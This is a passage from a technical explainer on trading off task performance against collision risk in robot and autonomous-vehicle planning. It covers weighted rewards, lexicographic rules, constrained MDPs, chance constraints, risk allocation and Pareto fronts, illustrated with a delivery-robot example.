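A practical objection to heavier penalties is that a beginner crashes often, so a realistic penalty can teach it never to move, and it then gets no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of the task shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives, even though the right penalty for a beginner does. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They leave it to future work to show that learning succeeds this way.

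Knox and colleagues also suggest stating every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit. The US Department of Transportation prices small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which it put at $11.6 million in 2020. If the delivery robot's time costs $0.50 a minute, one death counts as much as 23.2 million minutes. Route C then beats A if more than about one collision in 186,000 is fatal, even before counting injuries. Someone still has to estimate that fraction and defend the price, but others can challenge both numbers.

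### Later checks and a hierarchical reward

No later audit seems to have repeated the indifference test on newer rewards. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed added their terms together, and that the simplest collision penalties ignored severity. The only method they found for validating a reward was the manual one from Knox and colleagues.

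Their review describes a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle that never moves. The penalty for waiting grows until it exceeds the penalty for crashing. With the weights from the intersection example and no time limit, that would happen after 200 seconds. Some rewards favor waiting instead. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

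*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the checking. It represents the reward as an automaton, a model that moves between a few states as the drive becomes unsafe, uncomfortable or slow. Software then searches the combined model of car and reward for cases that break the designer's rules, such as a rule that no reward may increase once the situation is unsafe. The designer can then correct the reward before training starts.

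Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tried to improve the reward by arranging its objectives in levels. The top level covers collisions, leaving the road and reaching the destination. Traffic rules come next, then progress alongside a new term for driving risk, then driving style, then comfort. The risk term penalises the car for coming too close to other vehicles, so the car loses points before a collision happens. The required clearance grows with speed and stopping distance.

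Although the reward has levels, it is still a weighted sum on every step except the one that ends a drive. The weight is divided by four at each level down from progress to style to comfort, so a unit of progress counts as much as 16 units of comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars in simulation with and without the risk term, and tested them at three intersections they hadn't used in training.

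| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average, which matches the average fall in percentage points; the relative fall was about 42%. But the cars also left the road far more often. If both count as failures, the extra road departures offset 38% to 54% of the fall in collisions, depending on traffic density. The cars still collided on 39% of drives in dense traffic, which is far from safe, so the experiment is better evidence for including near misses in a reward than for these particular weights.

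### Ranking harm first

A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, needs no exchange rate between harm and the task. It compares options on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. With harm first, C beats A and B because it has the lowest collision probability, 0.002, and the times don't matter.

Any weight above 125 gives the same result as strict ranking for these three routes, but no finite weight does so for every set of routes. Strict ranking would choose a one-hour route with a collision probability of 0.0019 over C, although the robot would spend 50 extra minutes per trip to avoid one expected collision in 10,000 trips. A weighted sum would make the same choice only with a weight above 500,000 minutes (nearly a year) per collision.

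Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the assumption behind such a ranking as an axiom, "Safety First". Under this axiom, any safe prospect, however poor, is better than an excellent one with any chance $\varepsilon>0$ of the unsafe outcome. This violates the continuity axiom of standard utility theory, which the indifference test relies on. Driving scores worse than parking for every $q<1$, however rare collisions are, and better only at $q=1$, so there is no indifference point.

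Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where nobody would trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, also found strict ranking too rigid, because it rules out taking a minimal risk even for a large saving. Their lexicographic MDP therefore allows slack, a small loss on a higher-ranked objective in exchange for a better result on a lower-ranked one.

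The algorithm first solves the MDP for the top objective alone. If $Q_1(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ by that objective, it then keeps only the actions

$$A_2(s)=\{a:\ \max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le\eta\}$$

and optimises the second objective using those. Setting $\eta=0$ gives strict ranking. With a positive $\eta$ the robot can lose a little at every step, so the losses add up. If each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma<1$, the total loss is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Wray and colleagues therefore set $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$, which keeps the total within a chosen slack $\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a slack of 10 seconds, each action may lose a tenth of a second.

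Wray and colleagues tested this on real road maps of parts of 10 cities, with a car that could drive itself only on larger roads. When the driver was alert, the planner put travel time first, with 10 seconds of slack. When the driver was tired, it put avoiding manual driving first. In an example from Boston, the planner chose direct roads for an alert driver and longer roads with self-driving for a tired one. They also prove that when the ranking depends on the state like this, there may be no fixed set of weights that singles out the best policy. Ranking took only a little more computation than a weighted sum, at 16,219 seconds against 14,522 for the New York map. The model didn't include collisions, so the test doesn't measure how much harm the ranking prevents.

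### Rulebooks and minimum-violation planning

Self-driving cars have to follow many rules, which sometimes conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way of ranking them used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against injuring people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

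A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ breaks less badly. In one example, a car can either hit an obstacle or cross a double line into an empty lane. The car crosses the line because "don't collide" ranks above "don't cross the line".

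In a second example, the other lane has an oncoming vehicle, so both choices end in a collision. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Because this ranking is based on blame rather than harm, a car that followed it strictly would accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a slight one that was its own fault.

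The order can also leave some pairs of rules unranked, or put several on the same level, where designers can combine them with weights. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treat a weighted sum as the special case where all rules share one level, and strict ranking as the special case where each rule has its own. Most practical rulebooks presumably fall in between, so they still contain some exchange rates.

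Censi and colleagues note that when every rule has its own level, the result is the lexicographic order used in minimum-violation planning. When this kind of planner can't meet all its requirements, it looks for the path that breaks them least, starting with the most important. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines this approach with a form of temporal logic for continuously changing quantities such as speed and distance.

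### When no motion is free of risk

Giving safety absolute priority means that no saving in time can justify an injury, but a moving robot always has some chance of hitting someone. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner observe that a car's risk rises as soon as it starts moving. If the delivery robot can stay in its depot, where its collision probability is zero, a strict ranking will choose that over making the delivery.

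In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a related failure, the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops, even though a person could walk through. They argued that better predictions of each pedestrian would not solve this, because people make room for one another and a planner that ignores this finds no gap. They proposed modeling how the robot and the crowd move together. This can reveal safer paths, but it can't reduce the risk to exactly zero, so strict ranking would still favor waiting.

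A robot can also cause an accident by standing still, for example in a doorway or on a crossing, and a model that assigns zero risk to waiting leaves this out. Including this risk would get some frozen robots moving, but it would not move a robot that is parked safely in its depot.

Designers of ranked systems avoid freezing by making exceptions. Abouelazm and colleagues put progress near the top of their reward because a car trained with progress ranked last might learn to stay still. In one example from Censi and colleagues, the rule against being blocked by an obstacle ranks highest, above the rule for keeping a minimum distance from it, so the car squeezes past the obstacle rather than stopping.

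The minimum-distance rule is another exception. Every path that stays beyond the threshold scores zero on it, so many paths tie and the robot can use lower-ranked rules to choose among them. Collision probabilities rarely tie, so without a threshold, a difference of 0.0001 would decide the choice regardless of time, even though the error in most estimates is far larger.

The effect of such exceptions is clearest with slack. For example, a planner might accept any option whose collision probability is within the slack of the lowest available, then pick the fastest delivery among them. The lowest available probability is zero, because the robot can stay in its depot.

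| Slack on collision probability | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | Stays in the depot |
| 0.002 to just under 0.03 | Takes route C |
| 0.03 to just under 0.05 | Takes route B |
| 0.05 or more | Takes route A |

With slack, the robot can choose route B, which no weight could make it choose. But someone has to set the slack, and that determines how many collisions the robot may cause to save time. Raising the slack from 0.002 to 0.03 switches the robot from route C to route B and saves about 107 minutes for each extra collision.

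Within the slack, the robot ignores differences in harm. With a slack of 0.03, it would take B even if B were only one second faster than C, which over 1,000 trips would save less than 17 minutes in total and cause 28 extra collisions. A weighted sum with any sensible weight would favour C. Just beyond the slack, the robot would reject an option with a collision probability of 0.0301, however much time it saved.

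Allowing slack on harm works much like capping it. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) credits Pineda and colleagues with showing that planners can turn problems with caps into a series of lexicographic problems with slack. A cap also implies a trade-off rate between harm and task performance, because the multiplier that a solver attaches to the cap acts as a weight on each unit of harm.

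## Capping the probability of harm

Operators who can't say how much delay they would accept to avoid a collision may still be able to set a limit on collisions. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, argue for this approach with the example of an underwater vehicle that maps the seabed. It is hard to weigh a scientific discovery against the loss of the vehicle, so the operator can instead limit the chance of hitting the seafloor to, say, 0.1% and ask for the most useful path within that limit. Such a limit is a risk budget, meaning the largest probability or expected amount of harm allowed over a stated period or task. An arbitrary penalty on failure, by contrast, puts no explicit ceiling on how often a mission fails, as Tech Briefs notes in describing work by Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA.

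### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second running total and a limit on that total. Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads straight to a collision. If a trip ends at its first collision, the expected sum of $D$ over the trip is the probability of a collision. With a risk budget $\Delta$, the problem is

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\Delta.$$

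Solvers usually search over counts instead of policies. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ during one trip. Both totals are linear in these counts, so the problem becomes a linear programme:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{x\ge0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} C(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a)=\mathbf{1}[s'=s_0]+\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for each } s',\\
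& \sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le\Delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line applies to every state in which the trip is still under way. It requires the robot to act in a state as many times as it arrives there, counting the start of the trip as one arrival. For the grid robot whose "east" command works with probability 0.6, the line becomes $x=1+0.4x$, which gives the same 1.67 attempts as before. Once the solver has found the counts, the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

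The delivery robot makes only one choice, at the depot, so its counts are the shares of trips on each route:

$$\min\ 4x_A+7x_B+10x_C\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_A+x_B+x_C=1,\quad 0.05x_A+0.03x_B+0.002x_C\le0.03.$$

If the robot must use one route for every trip, its best choice is B, at 7 minutes, because A exceeds the budget and C is slower. The programme's solution is instead the earlier mixture of A and C, which uses A on about 58% of trips ($x_A=7/12$) and averages 6.5 minutes.

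A linear programme that has a solution has one with no more positive variables than constraints. Here there is one constraint per state and one for the budget, so even in larger problems the robot needs to choose at random in at most one state, between two actions. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) credits Feinberg and Shwartz with this result.

### The price of safety

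A solver can also handle the budget by moving it into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$. With $T$ as a policy's expected time and $p$ as its collision probability, the objective becomes

$$T+\lambda(p-\Delta).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this ranks policies as the weighted sum does, but the designer sets the budget and the solver finds the matching weight. In the example, that weight is 125 minutes per collision, at which A and C both score 10.25. Subtracting $125\times0.03=3.75$ leaves 6.5 minutes, the average time of the mixture.

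The multiplier is the rate at which average trip time rises as the budget is tightened. Tightening the budget from 0.03 to 0.029 would add 7.5 seconds to the average trip. Over 1,000 trips, the robot would take 125 more minutes and have one fewer expected collision. Above 0.05 the multiplier is zero, because route A already meets the budget. Below 0.002 no mixture of routes meets it, so the robot can't deliver at all.

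This exchange rate is worth checking in the solver's output, since an operator who chose a cap of 0.03 because it sounded strict might not have meant to accept one extra collision for every two hours of driving saved.

One way to find the multiplier is bisection, as in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The solver starts with one value that is too low and one that is too high, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the answer. For the delivery robot, the solver starts with 100 and 200. The robot takes A at 100, which breaks the budget, and C at 200, which leaves most of it unused. It takes C again at 150, and at 125 A and C tie. The robot then mixes the policy that takes A with the policy that takes C.

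Guessing the weight $\lambda$ by hand can give very poor results. Schmid and colleagues simulated a robot that could reach its target through a narrow slit or by a longer route. Raising $\lambda$ from 14 to 16 increased the robot's success rate only from 0.46 to 0.47, but raising it from 18 to 20 increased the success rate from 0.64 to 0.96 and the average cost of a successful run from 14.61 to 16.99.

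If the delivery robot may not mix routes, its best time jumps as the budget tightens. The best time is 7 minutes with a budget of 0.03 and 10 minutes with a budget of 0.029, so a reduction of 0.001 adds three minutes to each trip. Route B is also not optimal under any multiplier, for the same reason that it was not optimal under any weight.

### Should a robot randomise over danger?

Randomising saves half a minute per trip here and makes the problem easier to solve. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. McMahan (2024) nevertheless favours deterministic policies, and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* presents an algorithm that finds nearly optimal ones in reasonable time. The paper's example of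 what can go wrong is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. The car can run out because a cap on average fuel use still allows some trips to exceed the budget. McMahan's algorithm can instead require every possible trip to stay within the budget.

*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) adds practical objections to random behaviour: it is hard to reproduce and debug, raises questions of accountability, and can endanger a worker who has to step in by hand.

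A fixed schedule would deal with most of these. If the delivery robot takes A on seven trips in every 12 and C on the other five, in a published order, it gets the same averages with no random draw. But each trip on A still has a 0.05 chance of collision. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the general point that when a limit must hold at every step, mixing a forbidden action with a safe one brings the average within the limit, but the robot still exceeds the limit whenever it takes the forbidden action.

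The choice of route therefore depends on what the budget covers. If 0.03 is a limit on the collision rate over a year's deliveries, mixing A and C meets it. If it is a promise to the people on the pavement about each trip, route A is never allowed and the robot should take B. Meeting this stricter limit adds half a minute per trip.

### Chance constraints along a path

A robot steering around furniture has infinitely many possible paths, and it could hit something at any point on any of them. Planners for this problem use chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Later in 2008, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, distinguished two kinds with the example of a racing car. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of a crash at each instant. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of a crash anywhere between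 start and finish, which is usually what an operator has in mind:

$$P(\text{clear of obstacles at every step }1,\dots,N)\ge1-\Delta.$$

The exact probability is hard to compute because it depends on the robot's position at all $N$ steps jointly. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, avoids the calculation. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the planner allows a risk of $\delta_t$ at step $t$, the joint constraint is therefore sure to hold when

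$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\delta_t\le\Delta.$$

This doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Each $\delta_t$ then turns into a distance. Suppose the robot's position error towards a wall has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The planned path has to stay at least

$$m_t=\sigma_t\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t)$$

from the wall, where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t)$ is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability $\delta_t$. With these margins in place, nothing random is left in the problem, and an ordinary path planner can solve it.

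If the probability of hitting a wall is capped at 0.01 over 20 steps, an even split allows 0.0005 per step, which requires a margin of 3.29 standard deviations at every step. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the robot has to plan to stay 16.5 cm from the wall, and it may not find a path through a doorway.

The union bound counts overlapping events more than once, so a path looks more dangerous the more often the planner checks it. The independence assumption has the same weakness. Checking at 200 steps instead of 20 would raise the margin from 3.29 to 3.89 standard deviations, and checking at 2,000 would raise it to 4.42.

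### Spending the risk where it helps

The budget doesn't have to be split evenly. In Ono and Williams's example of the racing car, driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver takes the risk at the corner and leaves a wide margin elsewhere. Choosing the values of $\delta_t$ in this way is called risk allocation.

Suppose only two of the 20 steps are tight, because they pass through the doorway. Giving each of them 0.0045 cuts their margin to about 2.61 standard deviations, or 13.1 cm. The other 18 steps share the remaining 0.001, which keeps the total at 0.01. Each of those steps needs a margin of about 3.9 standard deviations, or 19.3 cm, and an open room has space for that.

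The planner doesn't know beforehand which steps are tight. The algorithm from Ono and Williams, called iterative risk allocation, finds them by repeated planning:

1. Split the budget evenly and plan a path.
2. At each step where the path stays clear of its margin, take back part of the risk that the step isn't using.
3. Share that risk equally among the steps where the path touches its margin.
4. Plan again, and stop when the cost no longer improves.

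In the doorway example, suppose the actual risk at the 18 roomy steps is negligible and each round moves 70% of their unused risk allowance to the two tight steps. After the first round, each tight step has an allowance of 0.00365 and a margin of 2.68 standard deviations. After the second, each has an allowance of about 0.0046 and a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations. Each new plan is at least as good as the last, because the old path still fits within the new margins.

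Ono and Williams tested this in a simulation of the underwater vehicle, using depth data from Monterey Bay. The planner had to keep the vehicle as close to the seafloor as possible over 20 steps, with at most a 0.05 chance of hitting it.

| Method | Average height above seafloor | Actual chance of failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with evenly spread risk | 99.3 | Below 0.00001 | 1.9 s |
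| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 0.037 | 4.1 s |
| Sampling with 20 particles | 51.1 | 0.085 | 481.2 s |

The older method used almost none of its budget and flew much higher as a result. The sampling method flew lowest but broke the limit, because 20 samples only approximate the probability. Iterative allocation still left about a quarter of the budget unused. In the later paper, Ono and Williams averaged results over 237 random problems and found a similar pattern, with an actual failure rate of 0.038 against the same limit. They also proved that choosing the allocation is a convex problem, so any local optimum is the best overall, if the dynamics are linear, the errors are normal, the objective is convex and the budget is at most 0.5. The iterative algorithm can still stop short of the best allocation, though in their tests a slower general method rarely did better, and then only slightly.

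The algorithm also needs to start from a path that satisfies every step's risk limit, but such a path may not exist when the allowed risk is split evenly between steps. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) handles this by moving allowed risk from steps that are below their limits to steps that exceed them, until the path satisfies every limit.

### Reallocating risk during the journey

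A robot that replans as it moves can reallocate its risk each time. It can also change how strongly it corrects its course after a disturbance. Stronger correction reduces the spread $\sigma_t$, which shrinks the margin, as a larger $\delta_t$ does. The margin multiplies these two effects, so choosing the correction strength and the risk allocation together is a nonconvex problem that solvers handle badly.

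In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) prepare 125 correction rules in advance. At each replanning step, the solver picks one rule and allocates the risk in a single optimisation, using a conservative convex approximation of $\Phi^{-1}$. In one simulated journey with one obstacle, the fastest of their three versions took 0.35 seconds on average, compared with 224 seconds for trying every rule in turn. The vehicle model appears to use steps of 0.1 seconds, so even 0.35 seconds would be too slow to replan at every step. Barbosa and Löfberg don't address whether a robot that has an acceptable plan now will be able to find one at the next step.

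*Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) splits the risk budget over obstacles as well as time steps, and the robot looks for a different plan when the current one exceeds its share. Most of these methods assume normally distributed errors, but *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a limit on the probability that a robot arm collides with obstacles whose size and position can follow any known distribution. The planner checks the limit one step at a time and replans six times a second. With a limit of 0.01 per step, it guarantees only that the risk over ten seconds of motion, or 60 steps, is at most 0.6.

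### What a tighter budget costs

Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, measured the price of safety for a simulated warehouse robot. The robot could drive through a zone where people pick goods or take a detour around the edge. Contact with a moving obstacle ended the trip. Their method, DORA-S, gives each step on the map the weight

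$$w+\lambda\big(-\log(1-\hat p)\big),$$

where $w$ is the estimated travel cost and $\hat p$ the estimated chance of contact. Adding these logarithms along a route gives the negative logarithm of the chance of completing it without contact, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can take risk into account.

DORA-S adjusts the multiplier after each trip $k$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{k}}\,(c_k-\Delta).$$

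Here $c_k$ is 1 if the trip ended in contact and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the step size, and the multiplier $\lambda$ must stay between zero and a fixed maximum. With a budget of 0.03, a contact raises $\lambda$ by $0.97\eta$ and a trip without contact lowers it by $0.03\eta$. These changes balance when 3% of trips end in contact. Constrained reinforcement learning uses similar updates to train policies.

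Without a budget, the contact rate was 0.307. As Arief and colleagues tightened the budget from 0.30 to 0.02, the rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the average cost of a trip rose about 52%, from 22.41 to 33.99. That is roughly 45 units of added cost for each contact avoided.

At intermediate budgets, the robot met the limit on average over the ten simulated warehouses but could exceed it in individual ones, because the multiplier keeps swinging between too low and too high. The swinging also helped at budgets of 0.20 and 0.10, where DORA-S had a cost of 25.49, against 29.35 for the best single policy that met the budget. No single route had a contact rate near 0.15, so the single policy had to use a much longer and safer one, while DORA-S alternated between two routes, as the delivery robot does when it mixes A and C.

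Part of the 52% may not reflect performance given up for safety. The reported figures seem to leave out the simulation's 80-point penalty for a contact, since that penalty alone would already average 21.4 points (80 times 0.268). If so, the figures cover only travel, which stops at a contact, so a robot that finishes more of its trips has a higher figure even if it drives the same route.

If failure is penalized too lightly, a planner can also choose plans that lead to it. In an early version of the study, one of the comparison planners chose actions to reach the failure state, because untried actions appeared to incur little loss and failure incurred no further loss. Arief and colleagues fixed this by applying the penalty to every method.

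### Failing on purpose

Schmid and colleagues show that this is a general flaw in the standard chance-constrained problem. The standard problem minimises the average cost of all runs, safe and unsafe, subject to a minimum probability of safety. If unsafe runs have a lower cost than safe ones, the best policy fails as often as the constraint allows, because each failure lowers the average.

The smallest example has two actions and requires the policy to be safe with probability at least 0.25. The first action has a cost of 0 and always fails, while the second has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time.

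| Policy | Chance of ending safely | Average cost | Cost of each safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the second action | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Take each action half the time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second policy is the only optimal one. It abandons half of all runs, which halves the chance of safety without improving performance in the runs that end safely. This may be acceptable if failure means a building gets slightly too warm. It makes no sense for an aircraft, because using less fuel by crashing is not a benefit.

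The remedy is to stop counting the cost of failed runs. Schmid and colleagues give each run $h$ a weight $a(h)$ between 0 and 1, which the optimiser chooses along with the policy:

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[a(h)\,\mathrm{cost}(h)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[a(h)\,\mathbf{1}[h\text{ is safe}]\big]\ge\alpha.$$

An unsafe run adds nothing to the required safety $\alpha$, so the optimiser can give it a weight of zero, and a low-cost failure then no longer lowers the total cost. If the weights were fixed at 0 for every unsafe run and 1 for every safe one, the policy could remove a high-cost run from the total by making it fail. The optimiser can therefore also give a high-cost safe run a weight of zero, in which case the run counts towards neither cost nor safety.

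In the two-action example, this removes the reason to fail but still allows failure. Always taking the second action and giving each safe run a weight of one half scores 0.25, the same as the policy that gives up half the time. Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation to choose the safest of the tied policies. As written, it doesn't break this tie, because it measures safety only over the weighted runs. They found no measurable ties in their larger problems.

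One of those larger problems is a simulated delivery robot that has to reach its target with probability 0.6 with as little drive effort as possible. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the remedy, it took more direct routes, and the average effort for a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs. In four further comparisons, the effort for successful runs fell by 1% to 24%. Under the standard policy, average effort was less than 1 for failed runs and 9 to 16 for successful ones, so the robot had barely moved before giving up.

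The method has been tested only in simulations of a robot with a two-dimensional position. It divides space and accumulated cost into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The grid also introduces an error in the safety probability. Schmid and colleagues bound this error, and a designer can offset it by requiring a higher safety probability than needed. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for each multiplier value on the grid. Its successful runs also had higher costs in three of the four comparisons.

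In these simulations, a run counts as a failure if the robot hits an obstacle or doesn't arrive in time. A robot that gives up at the start fails without hitting anything. With the remedy, failures happen while the robot is passing close to obstacles, so more of them are probably collisions. A designer who cares more about collisions than late parcels would need to cap the probability of each separately.

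## Computing every efficient trade-off

Planners that use a preset cap, weight or ranking return a single plan, so the operator doesn't see the alternatives.

A planner can instead compute the whole Pareto front and leave the choice until afterwards. This takes more computing, but people who can't state an exchange rate may still be able to choose between concrete results. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, add that a planner can use a finished front to answer later questions about the same objectives, such as which plan is fastest under a new cap, without another run.

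### How a model checker finds the front

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a model meets a formal requirement, either exactly or within a numerical error bound. Engineers also use its results as evidence that a finished policy is safe. The multi-objective version searches for policies that do well on several requirements or costs at once. It needs the costs and outcome probabilities in advance, but a robot without them can learn a Pareto front from experience.

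Forejt and colleagues added their method to PRISM, a widely used model checker. For two objectives, it works like this:

1. Combine the robot's MDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the task. For "collect the parcel, then deliver it", the automaton has three states: nothing done, collected and delivered. Each state of the combined model pairs a robot state with an automaton state, so a doorway counts as one state before the robot has the parcel and another afterwards. The robot meets the requirement when it reaches any state marked "delivered".
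2. Turn each objective into a running total. Reaching a target for the first time adds 1, so the expected total is the probability of reaching it.
3. Pick a weight for each objective and find the policy with the best weighted sum. The solver uses value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of its successors until they almost stop changing. It also computes each objective separately under that policy, which gives one point on the front.
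4. Use that point to bound the front from both sides. The robot can achieve the point, and any mixture of it with earlier points. No policy has a better weighted sum, so nothing lies beyond the straight line through the point that those weights define.
5. Find a place where the gap between the achievable points and these lines is still too large. Choose weights that test it, and solve again. Stop when every gap is below a set threshold.

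The method works because the expected totals of all policies form a convex shape if policies may choose actions at random, so optimizing weighted sums of the objectives can find every corner of the shape's front. There can be exponentially many corners, but the two-objective benchmarks from Forejt and colleagues needed only 2 to 11 points.

The bounds are only as accurate as the individual solutions. Value iteration stops when another round barely changes the values, but this doesn't guarantee that they are close to the true ones. Forejt and colleagues used a threshold of one in a million and found that smaller thresholds gave very similar results.

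### Running it on the three routes

The algorithm first minimises time alone, which gives route A, and then collisions alone, which gives route C. No policy can therefore average less than 4 minutes or have a collision probability below 0.002. Mixing A and C achieves every point on the line between them. At a collision probability of 0.03, the best average time could still be from 4 to 6.5 minutes.

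The third weighting is 125 minutes per collision. At this weighting, A and C tie and B scores worse, so no policy lies below the line from A to C. The gap is now zero, so the algorithm stops after three weightings without returning B.

If B took 6 minutes instead of 7, the third solution would be B, with a score of 9.75. The algorithm would then search the gaps on either side of B, using weights of 100 and about 143, find nothing better, and stop after five solutions.

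With the actual times, the best result under each cap depends on whether the robot may randomise:

| Cap on chance of collision | Best average time, randomising allowed | Best time, one fixed route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 minutes (A) | 4 minutes (A) |
| 0.04 | 5.25 minutes (A and C) | 7 minutes (B) |
| 0.03 | 6.5 minutes (A and C) | 7 minutes (B) |
| 0.02 | 7.75 minutes (A and C) | 10 minutes (C) |
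| 0.002 | 10 minutes (C) | 10 minutes (C) |

The front is the whole line from A to C if randomising is allowed, and only the three points A, B and C if it isn't.

Forejt and colleagues carry out a mixture of policies by having the robot choose one at random at the start and follow it throughout. The operator can't tell before the choice whether the trip will be risky.

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) compute the front over deterministic strategies only, because they care about what a robot does in one deployment rather than on average over many. They treat the surroundings as an opponent, so each strategy must complete the task whatever the surroundings do.

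Minimising the larger of the weighted costs, instead of their sum, can also select B. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called the weighted maximum. With time $T$, collision probability $p$ and a weight of 200, the score is $\max(T,\,200p)$. A and C both score 10 and B scores 7, so the method selects B, as it does at any weight between 140 and about 333. However, each weight gives only one point, and it is hard to tell beforehand which one.

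### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

All these fronts use a single exact value for route A's collision probability, but test trips might only place it between about 0.02 and 0.11. An interval MDP is a robust MDP that gives each probability a range of possible values, and the planner again optimizes for the worst case.

Suppose the planner uses this range for A and the exact figures for B and C. A's worst-case collision probability is 0.11. At a probability of 0.03, the line from A to C now passes through about 8.4 minutes. B takes only 7 minutes at that probability, so it is better than any mixture of A and C. A weighted sum would select B at any weight between 37.5 and about 107. Uncertainty about A alone is therefore enough to put B on the front, even when the planner can randomise.

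*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) adapts the model checker's algorithm to probabilities given as ranges. In each round of value iteration, the solver uses the least favourable probabilities within the ranges before it selects an action.

Hahn and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot whose movements were noisy. The robot had to reach a target without hitting anything while travelling as short a distance as possible. They divided its surroundings into a grid, which gave 204 states with four actions each. The chance of reaching a neighbouring cell was a range because it depended on where in its current cell the robot started. They computed the front, chose three points on it and simulated each strategy 500 times.

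| Required chance of success | Limit on average distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | Long route through open space |
| 0.90 | 45 | Random mixture of safe and reckless routes |
| 0.66 | 25 | Short route through a narrow passage |

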